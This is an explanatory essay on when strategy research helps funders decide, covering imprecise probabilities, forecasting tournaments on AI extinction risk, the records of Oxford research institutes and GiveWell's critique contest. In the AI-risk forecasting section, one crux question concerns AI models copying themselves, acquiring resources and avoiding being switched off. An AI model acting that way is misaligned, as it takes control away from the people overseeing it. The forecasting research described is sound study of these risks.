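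### When free evidence widens the range

Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected value for someone with exact probabilities. This can fail when the probabilities are ranges, because evidence sometimes widens a range, an effect statisticians call dilation.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give an example with two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how they are divided between the urns. Someone chooses an urn by tossing a fair coin, then draws a marble from it. The chance of black is exactly 50%, because any surplus of black marbles in one urn means an equal shortage in the other. You then learn that the marble came from urn X. That urn could hold anything from zero to ten black marbles, so your probability of black goes from 50% to a range of 0% to 100%.

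Suppose you can bet on the colour, winning 3 units if the marble is black and losing 1 if it is white. Before you learn which urn the coin toss selected, the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 unit. Afterwards, its expected value could be anything from −1 to 3. A cautious person who judges each option by its lowest expected value would then refuse the bet. They know in advance that they would refuse whichever urn it was, so they would pay up to 1 unit to avoid finding out. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld published a similar case in 2008.

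The committee picture helps explain what goes wrong. A member who is sure that all the black marbles are in urn X would like to know which urn the bet is on, because she would then bet on X, refuse to bet on Y, and make 1.5 units on average. A member who is sure that they are all in urn Y would also like to know. But neither member controls what the committee does with the answer, and the cautious committee refuses both bets.

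Bradley and Steele think it's irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, but they want to keep imprecise probabilities, so they replace the cautious rule with maximality. After learning the urn, the committee may then either bet or refuse. Since learning could turn out better or worse than not learning, maximality permits people to pay to stay ignorant but never requires it. Bradley and Steele add that no other decision rule for imprecise probabilities does better on this point. This defence is modest because a funder who follows maximality may still turn down a free study.

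One practical way to avoid the trap is to commit in advance to taking the bet, if possible, so that learning which urn it is does no harm. Another is to look inside the urn and count the marbles, which replaces the range with an exact probability. Suppose a programme would help under one of two parties and do harm under the other, but nobody knows which is which. Finding out who will win the election is like learning which urn it is. It doesn't help by itself, but it becomes very useful once someone has studied how each party would treat the programme. Dilation can therefore be a reason to do a larger study instead of none.

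### Actions that look good on many views

Research can help without settling every disagreement. Suppose researchers discover programme C, which produces 160 units for certain. If the committee's estimates for B run from 20% to 50%, B is worth at most 150 units, so every member prefers C to both A and B. Even if the estimates run from 1% to 90%, every member still prefers C to A, so the funder can rule out A without knowing whether B works.

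The difficulty is that the 160 units must include all the long-run effects. In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) think we can sometimes be reasonably confident about these effects, for example, that nuclear disarmament would change the future for the better. DiGiovanni is much more doubtful. He argues that unawareness may undermine even work that seems robustly good, such as reducing existential risk from AI.

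People have learned some facts about the long-run future. The Earth should remain habitable for complex life for around another billion years, and the fossil record suggests that natural events are unlikely to wipe out humanity this century. Thinking about the future also led people to discover that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks. These facts help to show what is at stake and where the danger lies, but they are much less useful for predicting what a particular grant will do.

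Research on bednets has the same limitation. Many of the studies that Mogensen cites find that parents have fewer children when more of them survive, which offsets the effect on population, while others find that the offset is only partial. These studies make real progress on estimating how bednets affect population, but a donor can't learn from them whether a larger population would bring more inventions or do more damage to the environment, or which of these matters more in the long run.

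A funder can also decide to set aside the effects it is clueless about. DiGiovanni notes that people who think this is legitimate should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits, whereas people who think we must always form a best guess should look for as many strange considerations as possible. Working out who is right is a task for strategy research, and the answer could change where a lot of money goes.

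### When to stop deliberating

Gathering more evidence can't fully solve the problem of cluelessness. Thorstad and Mogensen point out that gathering evidence is also an action, and we are as clueless about its long-run effects as about those of most other actions. They suggest asking which way of making decisions is reasonable, since that can be easier to answer than which decision is right.

They think the answer depends on the stakes. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather substantial evidence and build detailed models of the long-term effects. Someone with $500 should pass the decision to a larger organisation if possible, or do a quick version of the same analysis. Someone deciding whether to get out of bed should gather no evidence. This fits the earlier calculations, in which an answer was worth more when it informed how a larger sum was spent.

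Their other argument is that simple rules of thumb, or heuristics, can be more accurate as well as cheaper. Suppose you want to predict how many miles a car will last. A statistical model should include the make and the design, but adding the weight of the driver will probably make its predictions worse. In general:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Bias is a model's tendency to predict too high or too low, and variance is how much its predictions change when it is fitted to different data. A more complicated model usually has less bias but more variance, because it picks up accidental patterns in the data. In some settings, a crude rule predicts better. For example, people who have heard of only one of two tennis players do quite well by predicting that this player will win.

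A long strategic analysis could easily have the driver's-weight problem, because each speculative consideration adds another guess that may swing the conclusion. But psychologists know that the tennis rule works because they can check who won, and nobody can check which rule of thumb has the best effects over the next thousand years. *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* asks why success on local problems should carry over to such long timescales. The argument from variance is a good reason to distrust complicated models of the far future, but it doesn't show which simple rule to trust.

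### Is the promise of better prediction circular?

The LessWrong commenter who challenged Rozendal and colleagues had a simpler worry than the philosophers, namely that people predict too poorly for strategy research to be worthwhile. The person replying on Convergence's behalf wrote that "to get better predictive ability, we need to do strategy research," and added that Convergence wasn't recommending everything that looks like strategy research.

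In a related exchange further down the page, one reader wanted very rich funders to put some money into projects that most people consider crazy, for the sake of a few big successes. Another answered that this makes sense only if such projects do good on average, and that large changes to a complex system probably do harm. The first reader objected that we are equally clueless about the effects of inaction. The second replied that funders need a model that is "at least somewhat predictive" before they can judge the expected value of anything.

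Convergence's reply is circular if it is meant as evidence that strategy research works. Researchers need some ability to predict to choose good questions and recognise good answers, and Convergence assumes that the research will supply that ability. The reply needn't be circular as a plan, because a forecaster who starts slightly better than chance can improve, just as people used crude tools to make better ones. But forecasters need a way to find out when they are wrong that doesn't depend on the judgment they are trying to improve.

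Researchers can measure their accuracy on short-range questions. In the funder's original problem, with a 25% chance that B works, a study had to be right more than 60% of the time to be worth anything, so improving from 55% to 65% would turn a worthless study into one worth about $625,000. Roughly a hundred questions with known answers would be enough to tell the two accuracy levels apart, and researchers could collect that many from elections, laws and company announcements within a few years.

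They can't do this for an action's total effect on the long-run future, because no one has ever learned the answer to such a question. DiGiovanni suggests a partial substitute: testing forecasting methods in fields where people have discovered crucial considerations at different rates, to see which methods work best as these discoveries become more frequent. A method that failed in fields with only a few such discoveries would be a poor choice for the far future, but even a method that passed would still have to work on a question much harder than any in the test.

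## Can one tell in advance which answers would change minds?

Before paying for a study, a funder could ask the people it hopes to influence which results would change their minds. If none would, the funder can save its money. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tried this on the unusually persistent disagreement over whether AI will wipe out humanity.

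### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute first tested whether argument alone would bring people's views closer together. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to a post that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 were experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

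*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For any AI catastrophe, including extinction, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

The experts and superforecasters often agreed about the next few years of AI, and where they differed, both could be far too cautious. The experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

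By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* explains that both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the scores that language models later achieved on three tests.

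| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If these results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 17 to 1. But they probably reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, so the combined odds may be little better than the two or three to one from a single test. The results are also weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can expect rapid progress and still think it will be safe.

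### Looking for cruxes

Some critics suspected that the superforecasters hadn't properly engaged with the arguments about AI, so in April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants.

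Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Rosenberg and colleagues judged that both sides did this well.

The sceptics and the concerned participants still disagreed. The question was now whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited policy responses to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to pay attention.

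The project's other aim was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's views. Participants and staff thought of about 250, and the staff turned the most promising into 33 questions that would be settled by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each, estimating how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. They also spent about an hour on each of four more detailed questions, including one about growth up to 2070.

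The question expected to do most to bring the sides together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

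The 5% comes from the forecasts of the two people in that pair, who are given the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, would stay at about 0.2% whatever METR found. Yael started at 22.9% and would go up to 30.5% if METR found the abilities and down to 19.4% if it didn't. They would therefore disagree more if METR found the abilities and less if it didn't.

Yael thought a positive finding had a 31.5% chance. At that probability, the gap after the answer would average 22.7 points, the same as today, because anyone who expects to be less worried tomorrow should already be less worried now. The gap shrinks in the calculation only because Rosenberg and colleagues combined Yael's 31.5% with Blake's 15%, which makes the reassuring result more likely than Yael thinks it is.

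### What the questions left unexplained

Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that any single near-term question could explain only about 5 to 10% of the disagreement. They didn't ask for forecasts that assumed several answers at once, so we can't tell how much all the questions would explain together, because the answers might mostly repeat the same information.

Arithmetic also limits how much the sceptics could expect their estimates to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, since that alone would raise the average of their possible future estimates above 0.1%.

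The two sides also wanted different information. For the concerned group, the most informative near-term question was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more.

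So each side would be most influenced if people like themselves changed their minds. This is useful to know, but it's a poor research agenda, because a funder would still have to find out what evidence would persuade those researchers or superforecasters.

Several popular topics turned out to be weak cruxes. The median person on each side wouldn't change their estimate of the risk after learning whether the American economy grew by 4% a year to 2030, or whether the government required companies to test AI systems before release. The 22 participants disagreed about what much faster growth, above 15% a year worldwide by 2070, would imply. Ten thought it would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight a lower risk, and four no change. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show how powerful AI had become. Arguing about what such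 growth would mean may be more useful than arguing about whether it will happen.

An astonishing event can also be a weak crux. In 2023, the median concerned participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematics problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. Levent Alpöge has since used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But participants had predicted that success in mathematics would hardly affect their views on catastrophe. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was slightly lower if AI succeeded (20%) than if it failed (about 24%).

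Much of the disagreement was about timing. Over the next thousand years, the median concerned participant saw a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the median sceptic 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. We are unlikely to learn much about 2450 from events before 2030. The sides also differed in how far they trusted long theoretical arguments, a disagreement about evidence in general and not only about AI.

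### Conditional trees

The institute also developed a more systematic way to find informative questions, which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested on the risk of extinction from AI. It works like this:

1. Choose the ultimate question and ask each person for a probability. Here, it was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100.
2. Ask them to name events that have at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. The institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, usually asking for one event by 2030, one by 2050 and one by 2070.
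3. Turn each event into a question with precise rules for deciding the answer. This produced 75 questions.
4. Ask forecasters how likely each event is, and what the ultimate probability would be if it happened.
5. Score each question by how much its answer would change the forecaster's view on average.
6. Arrange the best questions in a tree and ask for a probability at the end of every branch.

Forecasters don't need to say what they would think if the event didn't happen, because it follows from their other answers. Let p be the probability of the ultimate outcome, c the chance of the event, and p₁ the probability of the outcome if the event happens. The probability if it doesn't happen is:

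p₀ = (p − c × p₁) / (1 − c)

The score uses a standard measure of uncertainty, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when someone is certain. The share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would remove, on average, is:

score = 1 − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)] / H(p)

A question that reveals the outcome itself scores 100%, and one that changes nothing scores zero.

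We can apply this score to the funder's programme B, which has a 25% chance of working. Suppose another charity is running a trial of something similar. An adviser thinks the trial has a 20% chance of success, and that success would raise B's chance of working to 45%. If the trial fails, B's chance must be (0.25 − 0.2 × 0.45) / 0.8, or 20%. The score is about 4.3%, which would be quite high compared with the institute's AI questions.

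### Were these questions better than the popular ones?

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular ones about AI, mostly from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Seven or eight sceptical superforecasters rated each question. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, McCaslin and colleagues' were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Chance alone would produce a result like this about one time in 40. For later questions, theirs scored 11 times as high, but that difference could more easily be chance.

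The scores were still low. The best question, whether AI would kill more than a million people by 2050 without anyone intending it and the world would then respond ineffectively, scored 6.3%. The best of the popular questions, whether researchers would succeed in aligning very advanced AI, scored 0.28%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the platforms. Their users choose questions that interest them, and nobody had picked the platforms' questions for what they would reveal about extinction. The superforecasters who judged the questions had also helped choose most of the 13 new ones from the full set of 75.

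One person's answers can also greatly change the average score in a group of eight. The top question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like their bank accounts, elections or the internet. Its average score was 3.6%, but one superforecaster's answers gave it 25%. Without that person, the average would be about 0.5%.

Experts who were worried about AI gave different ratings, though only four to six of them rated each question. They gave 4.2% to a popular Metaculus question about whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040, which ranked third out of the 13 questions they rated. They also found questions about 2050 and 2070 around nine times as informative as those about 2030, so a funder has to decide long before the most informative answers arrive.

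The method also takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews and fewer questions for most purposes, possibly with language models doing some of the work.

### Do people know what would change their minds?

All these scores rely on people predicting their own reactions. McCaslin and colleagues say there is little evidence about how well people do this, and the forecasters often began with answers that couldn't all be true. For example, someone might give extinction a 1% chance, but also see a 20% chance of an event that would raise it to 10%. The second answer implies that the chance of extinction is at least 2%. The survey prompted people to fix contradictions like this, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

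The superforecasters had rated most of the questions two months earlier, spending about a minute on each instead of 20, so we can check whether their scores were stable. The correlation between the two rounds was 0.99 for the later questions but only 0.03 for the 2030 questions. The person whose answers gave the bank-account question 25% had given it 1.8% in the first round. A question about the growth of AI revenue scored zero with everyone who rated it in the first round, then ranked second for 2030 in the second. The extra thinking time, changes in the wording of some questions and news about AI could explain part of these differences. Still, a funder who commissioned research based on the first round would have chosen quite different topics from one who used the second.

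It may be even harder to predict what would change someone else's mind. To narrow down the 75 questions, the institute asked five colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views well to guess which questions those experts would find most informative. For the 2030 questions, the ones the colleagues ranked highly tended to score badly with the experts, and one that the institute had picked at random from the bottom half came second. The guesses were moderately good for the later questions. With so few experts, much of this could be noise, but it's a reason for researchers to ask their intended readers directly.

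People also change their minds for reasons that nobody listed in advance. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one superforecaster's estimate of the extinction risk rose from 0.1% to 0.4%, and another's from 1% to 4.2%. The group's average rose from 0.25% to 0.94%, although none of the tree's questions was due to be answered before 2030. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or thinking through the scenarios may have caused the change.

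A proper test would wait for the answers, ask people for their new estimates and compare them with what they had predicted. McCaslin and colleagues propose doing this from 2030. The institute's check on the 38 tournament questions cannot replace this test because it measured how well people predicted events, and someone could be good at that while having little idea how they would react to the answers. Questions in faster-moving fields would give results sooner, and the institute has already run a conditional-tree experiment on baseball games. A funder could also run a small test by writing down, before each study, how it expects to respond to each possible result.

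A single probability may also hide why two people disagree. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance, not chance. Its example is a die on which one side definitely has a star and three others might. Asked how confident they are of rolling a star, one person could reasonably say one in six, counting only the side they know about. Another might say four in six, counting every side that could have a star. If sceptics and concerned forecasters treat ignorance differently in this way, part of the gap between them may not be about AI, and no fact about AI would remove that part.

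### Changing a belief without changing a decision

The score measures how much a belief moves, not how valuable the information is to someone making a decision. The funder in the example should switch from programme A to B only if B's chance of working is above one in three. A success in the other charity's trial would raise that chance to 45%, so the trial could change the grant. Knowing the result would be worth seven units of good on average, or 700,000 dollars.

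Suppose B also needs permission from a health ministry. The adviser thinks there is a 75% chance that the ministry will agree, and that B has a 32% chance of working if it does and a 4% chance if it doesn't. The question of whether the ministry will agree scores 8.9%, about twice as much as the trial. But the funder would choose A whatever the ministry said, so the answer is worth nothing, and anyone who ranked the two questions by score would investigate the wrong one.

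The same could be true of the argument about AI. One participant in the 2023 project thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". For someone with that view, studying which responses work would be more useful than settling who is right about the risk. A foundation dividing its money among several risks has more reason to care who is right because, all else equal, the next dollar spent on a 20% risk does about 170 times as much good as one spent on a 0.12% risk.

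## What has strategy research produced, and who acted on it?

People have worked full-time on strategy research for about twenty years, so we can look at what they found and whether anybody used it. The Future of Humanity Institute has the longest record. Nick Bostrom opened it in Oxford in 2005 with funding for three years, and it lasted nearly nineteen. Sandberg, who joined in 2006, wrote the institute's final report and warns that it is neither complete nor unbiased. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* is an outside journalist's account, but the magazine that published it takes money from the institute's largest funder.

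### Nineteen years and about £22 million

The first money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million, a small part of which went to Bostrom. The funding that Sandberg lists up to 2016 totals about £4.2 million. Three-fifths of it came through Martin's school at Oxford, and the rest came from private donors and the reinsurance company Amlin. Larger grants followed the success of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, including £14.9 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017 and 2018. The main grants add up to roughly £22 million, but much of the largest went unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy restricted hiring at the institute, which it housed.

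Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, the institute's best-known book, while the institute was small and fairly poor. In the early years it had three paid researchers besides him, and they did some less important work because somebody would fund it. Their first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory. *Superintelligence* began in 2009 as a book about existential risk in general, but the chapter on AI outgrew the others.

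This is weak evidence that a few good people with a little freedom matter more than a large budget, because it rests on one book and the larger budget had only a few years to produce results before the university froze hiring in 2020.

### Findings that could change a decision

The institute's macrostrategy work was based on the assumption that people can study humanity's long-term prospects with some rigour and learn something useful for decisions. Some of its findings could clearly change a decision, at least for someone who accepts their premises.

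The best example is an argument Bostrom published in 2003, that people who want to develop technology as fast as possible should put safety first. Speed seems important because, if the universe's resources could support an enormous number of good lives, every year's delay in using them wastes a great deal. But if a good future would last a billion years, starting it a thousand years late loses a millionth of its value. Raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point loses a hundredth, which is 10,000 times as much. This is a crucial consideration, and Bostrom found it with hardly any data, two years before the institute opened.

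Another example is the "unilateralist's curse", which Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described in 2016. Suppose five laboratories are each deciding whether to publish the same dangerous result, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty laboratories and the same individual error rate, it is 88%. Each laboratory should therefore give weight to the others' decisions or, better, help set up an institution that decides for all of them. A journal editor or a funder could apply this advice immediately.

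Some strategy research has given us less reason to worry. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that we can explain why we see no alien civilisations without the common assumption that civilisations tend to destroy themselves, which would be bad news for ours. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the galaxy contains 1,000 civilisations and a 50% chance that it contains only ours. The average is about 500, but it wouldn't be surprising to see no others. Scientists are far more uncertain than this about how often life and intelligence arise, so the absence of visible aliens is only weak evidence that we are doomed.

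The institute's most cited work was closer to ordinary science. During the pandemic, Jan Brauner and colleagues estimated how well different government measures slowed COVID, and Sandberg reports that their article became one of the ten most cited in the history of *Science*. Two other researchers at the institute, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation. Sandberg describes this figure as widely cited and misunderstood, so a high citation count isn't evidence that readers understood the work.

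### Who used the institute's work?

Sandberg compares the institute to a greenhouse. Its researchers looked for a neglected topic, showed that progress was possible, attracted people to it, and let it go once it could survive elsewhere. AI governance, the study of how societies should manage powerful AI, followed this pattern closely. The programme Allan Dafoe started on it in 2017 became the institute's largest team, then left the university in 2021 as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI says in its 2025 annual report that it took its largest-ever group of year-long visitors and that people from its programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute.

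Eight of the researchers also gave evidence to the British parliament, Bostrom addressed the United Nations, and the British prime minister quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* in a 2021 speech to the UN. According to 80,000 Hours, Ord contributed to a UN report that called for AI regulation, new international institutions for existential risks, and a laboratory to monitor long-term issues. This suggests that officials were listening, but we can't tell from it what any government did differently.

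The clearest influence was on the people building AI, and it's hard to say whether it did good. Ough reports that Elon Musk praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and that Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on AI risk. Both men then helped to found OpenAI. Bostrom may deserve a little of the credit if OpenAI made the industry more careful, or a little of the blame if it started a dangerous race. Jan Leike, who spent a period at the institute, later helped to create the method of training AI with human feedback, which made language models much better at following instructions and much easier to sell. Bostrom advised working out whether an effect is good or bad before estimating its size, but nobody has managed to do this for his book.

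### The institute's account of its failures

Sandberg lists mistakes in running the organisation. Its leaders put too little effort into relations with the university, misjudged how other departments would receive their messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as the staff grew to about 40. He doesn't list a research programme that reached the wrong answer or a question that people worked on for years without progress, though an institute with so many speculative projects must have had some of both. His closest example is the ethics of human enhancement, where the debate settled into fixed positions without a consensus. By then, the institute was moving to existential risk and AI because they looked more important, which is a good reason for strategy researchers to change topics.

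In Ough's account of the quarrel with the university, the philosophers valued articles in prestigious journals, while the institute's staff valued ideas that could improve the world. A donor offered to pay for an expansion of the institute's COVID forecasts, but it never happened because the university's rules made the money too hard to accept. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. In 2023, the university suspended Bostrom while it investigated an offensive email about race that he had sent in 1996 and for which he had apologised. The investigation ended in his favour.

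The university closed the institute in April 2024. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. The closure is therefore poor evidence about the quality of the research, but it does show that strategy researchers can lose several years of work by neglecting a relationship unrelated to their subject.

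### A more academic approach

The Global Priorities Institute worked in the same university but followed academic customs much more closely. It opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and £2 million promised by two private donors, according to the EA Forum's entry *Global Priorities Institute*. Open Philanthropy later recommended two grants worth about £2.4 million. The institute used philosophy, economics and psychology to study how to do the most good, and aimed to interest other academics in the question.

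The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. Its published history describes 20 academic workshops and lists 14 university places, including at MIT and Stanford, that people from its economics training programme went on to. The papers on cluelessness by Mogensen and by Thorstad and Mogensen came from the institute.

The institute's publications include several criticisms of ideas that had motivated much of the field. David Thorstad challenged the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, and Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argued that standard population models don't make reducing this risk uniquely cost-effective. This is to the institute's credit, because funders learn little from researchers who only find reasons to fund them. But the history measures success in papers, events and careers, and doesn't name a donor or government that changed a decision.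 It shows that the institute succeeded as an academic department, but not whether it improved anyone's strategy.

### How AI welfare reached an AI company

80,000 Hours argues that macrostrategy has been influential, and gives AI welfare as an example. AI welfare is the question of whether AI systems could be conscious or otherwise deserve moral consideration. 80,000 Hours credits Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who were looking for neglected issues that might be enormous. Anthropic now has AI welfare on its agenda, and researchers at other major AI companies are considering whether AI could be conscious.

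Over more than a decade, a small group of people turned the moral status of AI from a strange philosophical question into one that a company could investigate. The two institutes' publications show some of the steps. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about the question in 2011, and Shulman and Bostrom wrote about sharing the world with digital minds in 2021. The Future of Humanity Institute then started a programme on the subject under Robert Long. In 2023, Long and Patrick Butlin were among the researchers who compared existing AI systems with the leading scientific theories of consciousness, and in 2024 they and eight others wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*.

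This is probably the best case for strategy research on record, since few people were working on the question when the group began. But chatbots that talk like people have since arrived, and they would surely have led somebody to ask whether they have feelings, so the group may only have brought the question forward by a few years. Being on a company's agenda is also only an early kind of success, and how much good it does depends on whether AI systems have interests and whether companies end up treating them better.

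80,000 Hours also cites wild animal welfare, which grew out of work by researchers such as the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. Like AI welfare, it began when someone noticed a large group of possible victims whom almost everybody had ignored. Strategy researchers may be better at finding such groups than at comparing known causes, because they can identify a neglected group with one good argument but don't have the numbers to rank it against malaria or nuclear war.

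### Had researchers already found the big insights?

In 2019, Max doubted that desk research could reliably find many more crucial considerations, partly because of the Future of Humanity Institute's record. Given how much people had invested there and elsewhere, he expected to be able to name more valuable results from the previous five years than he could. He accepted that some results were useful, such as the finding that human-made risks are much greater than natural ones. But he preferred projects that needed few resources and had clear answers, such as a list of AI milestones for forecasters or a readable summary of why the Industrial Revolution happened when and where it did.

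Kristoffersson replied on behalf of Convergence that the idea of reducing existential risk had come from this type of research, and he expected more of it to produce similar insights. Both sides agreed that the next few years would be a test, though Kristoffersson added that foundational work may take time to produce results.

Strategy research from the five years Max had in mind includes the unilateralist's curse, the first research agenda for AI governance, and an influential report on malicious uses of AI. But the insights that most changed people's aims, on astronomical waste and on AI as an existential risk, were older. We would expect this if researchers find the biggest insights first, and it fits Max's view.

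Some of the institute's other work resembled Max's cheap projects. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about when they expected human-level AI, and later surveys in 2022 and 2023 showed the expected dates getting closer. Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report on China's AI capabilities corrected several common misconceptions about competition with the United States. A funder who agreed with Max could have supported the same institute for different reasons.

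Convergence's later work, including its division of strategy research into four parts and its list of crucial questions, mostly organises questions without answering them. If the test was whether Convergence would produce new crucial considerations within a few years, Max was closer to right.

The wider field has done better. In 2025, ACS Research published *Gradual Disempowerment*, about the slow loss of human influence to AI. The same year, Forethought published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which argues that people should start preparing for many neglected AI challenges as well as misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend. 80,000 Hours says people now work on a wider range of AI risks partly because of macrostrategy research, and cites efforts to measure disempowerment in society as one example.

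Max could fairly answer that these papers came six years after the argument, when rapid progress in AI had given researchers many new facts to think about. He could also say that the papers add risks to a list but don't offer crucial considerations, which have to change someone's high-level aims. A person who already worked on making AI go well could read both papers and keep the same aim.

Forethought's *Better Futures* series is a stronger candidate. It is about what a really good future would look like and how people can make one more likely, which raises the question of whether avoiding catastrophe should be the main goal. Someone persuaded to change goals would have to rethink most of their plans. 80,000 Hours lists Longview Philanthropy as doing grantmaking research on "better futures", so at least one grantmaker has taken notice.

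So Max was probably too pessimistic about whether people would find new ideas worth acting on. It is still unclear whether the new ideas are as valuable as the old ones. The test can't settle this because neither side said in 2019 what would count as a success, who would judge it, or by when.

### Paying people to change your mind

Prize contests give a better measurement, because the funder states its question in advance, pays a known amount, and can report what it learned. In September 2022, GiveWell asked the public to criticise its cost-effectiveness analyses. It received 49 entries and gave two first prizes of $20,000, eight prizes of $5,000 and 39 of $500. It also paid $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute for an earlier critique that inspired the contest.

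That critique concerned deworming, which GiveWell believed raised children's incomes later in life. GiveWell had assumed that the benefit stays constant, and the critics argued that it fades. Happier Lives Institute's *Four prize-winning posts from 2022* says that accounting for the fading shrinks the total economic benefit by 60%. GiveWell expected to lower its estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness by only 10 to 30%, and roughly estimated that the change would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding.

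To estimate the value of this information, suppose that deworming looked exactly as good as the next-best programme before the critique. If its true value is 10% lower, moving $2 million to the other programme gains as much as an extra $200,000 in donations. If its true value is 30% lower, moving $8 million gains as much as an extra $2.4 million. Either way, the critique was worth at least ten times its $20,000 prize, if it was right and the money moved.

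The other entries had smaller effects. Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present suggested several corrections to GiveWell's analysis of water chlorination, and GiveWell expected these to change its estimate for one programme by roughly 5 to 10%. GiveWell thought the contest might shift money between programmes but was unlikely to change which charities it recommended.

The other first prize went to Noah Haber, who argued that GiveWell was vulnerable to the optimizer's curse. If ten programmes each do 100 units of good, and a funder's estimates are scattered around that value with a standard deviation of 30, the highest estimate will average about 146. A funder who always picks the highest will therefore be disappointed, and will tend to favour programmes with weak evidence because their estimates vary most. Haber proposed ranking programmes by a pessimistic estimate, such as one that the true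 value has an 80% chance of exceeding.

A year later, GiveWell accepted part of this in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. It would routinely publish a range for the important numbers in its models. For example, its best guess for a bednet programme in Uganda was 18 times the value of giving people cash, with a middle range of 7 to 27 times. But it refused to rank programmes by pessimistic estimates, because it already marks down weak evidence (it had cut the main deworming result by 87%) and didn't want to do so twice. GiveWell didn't expect the change to shift its grants much, and admitted that it may never know which approach is better because it rarely learns the true values.

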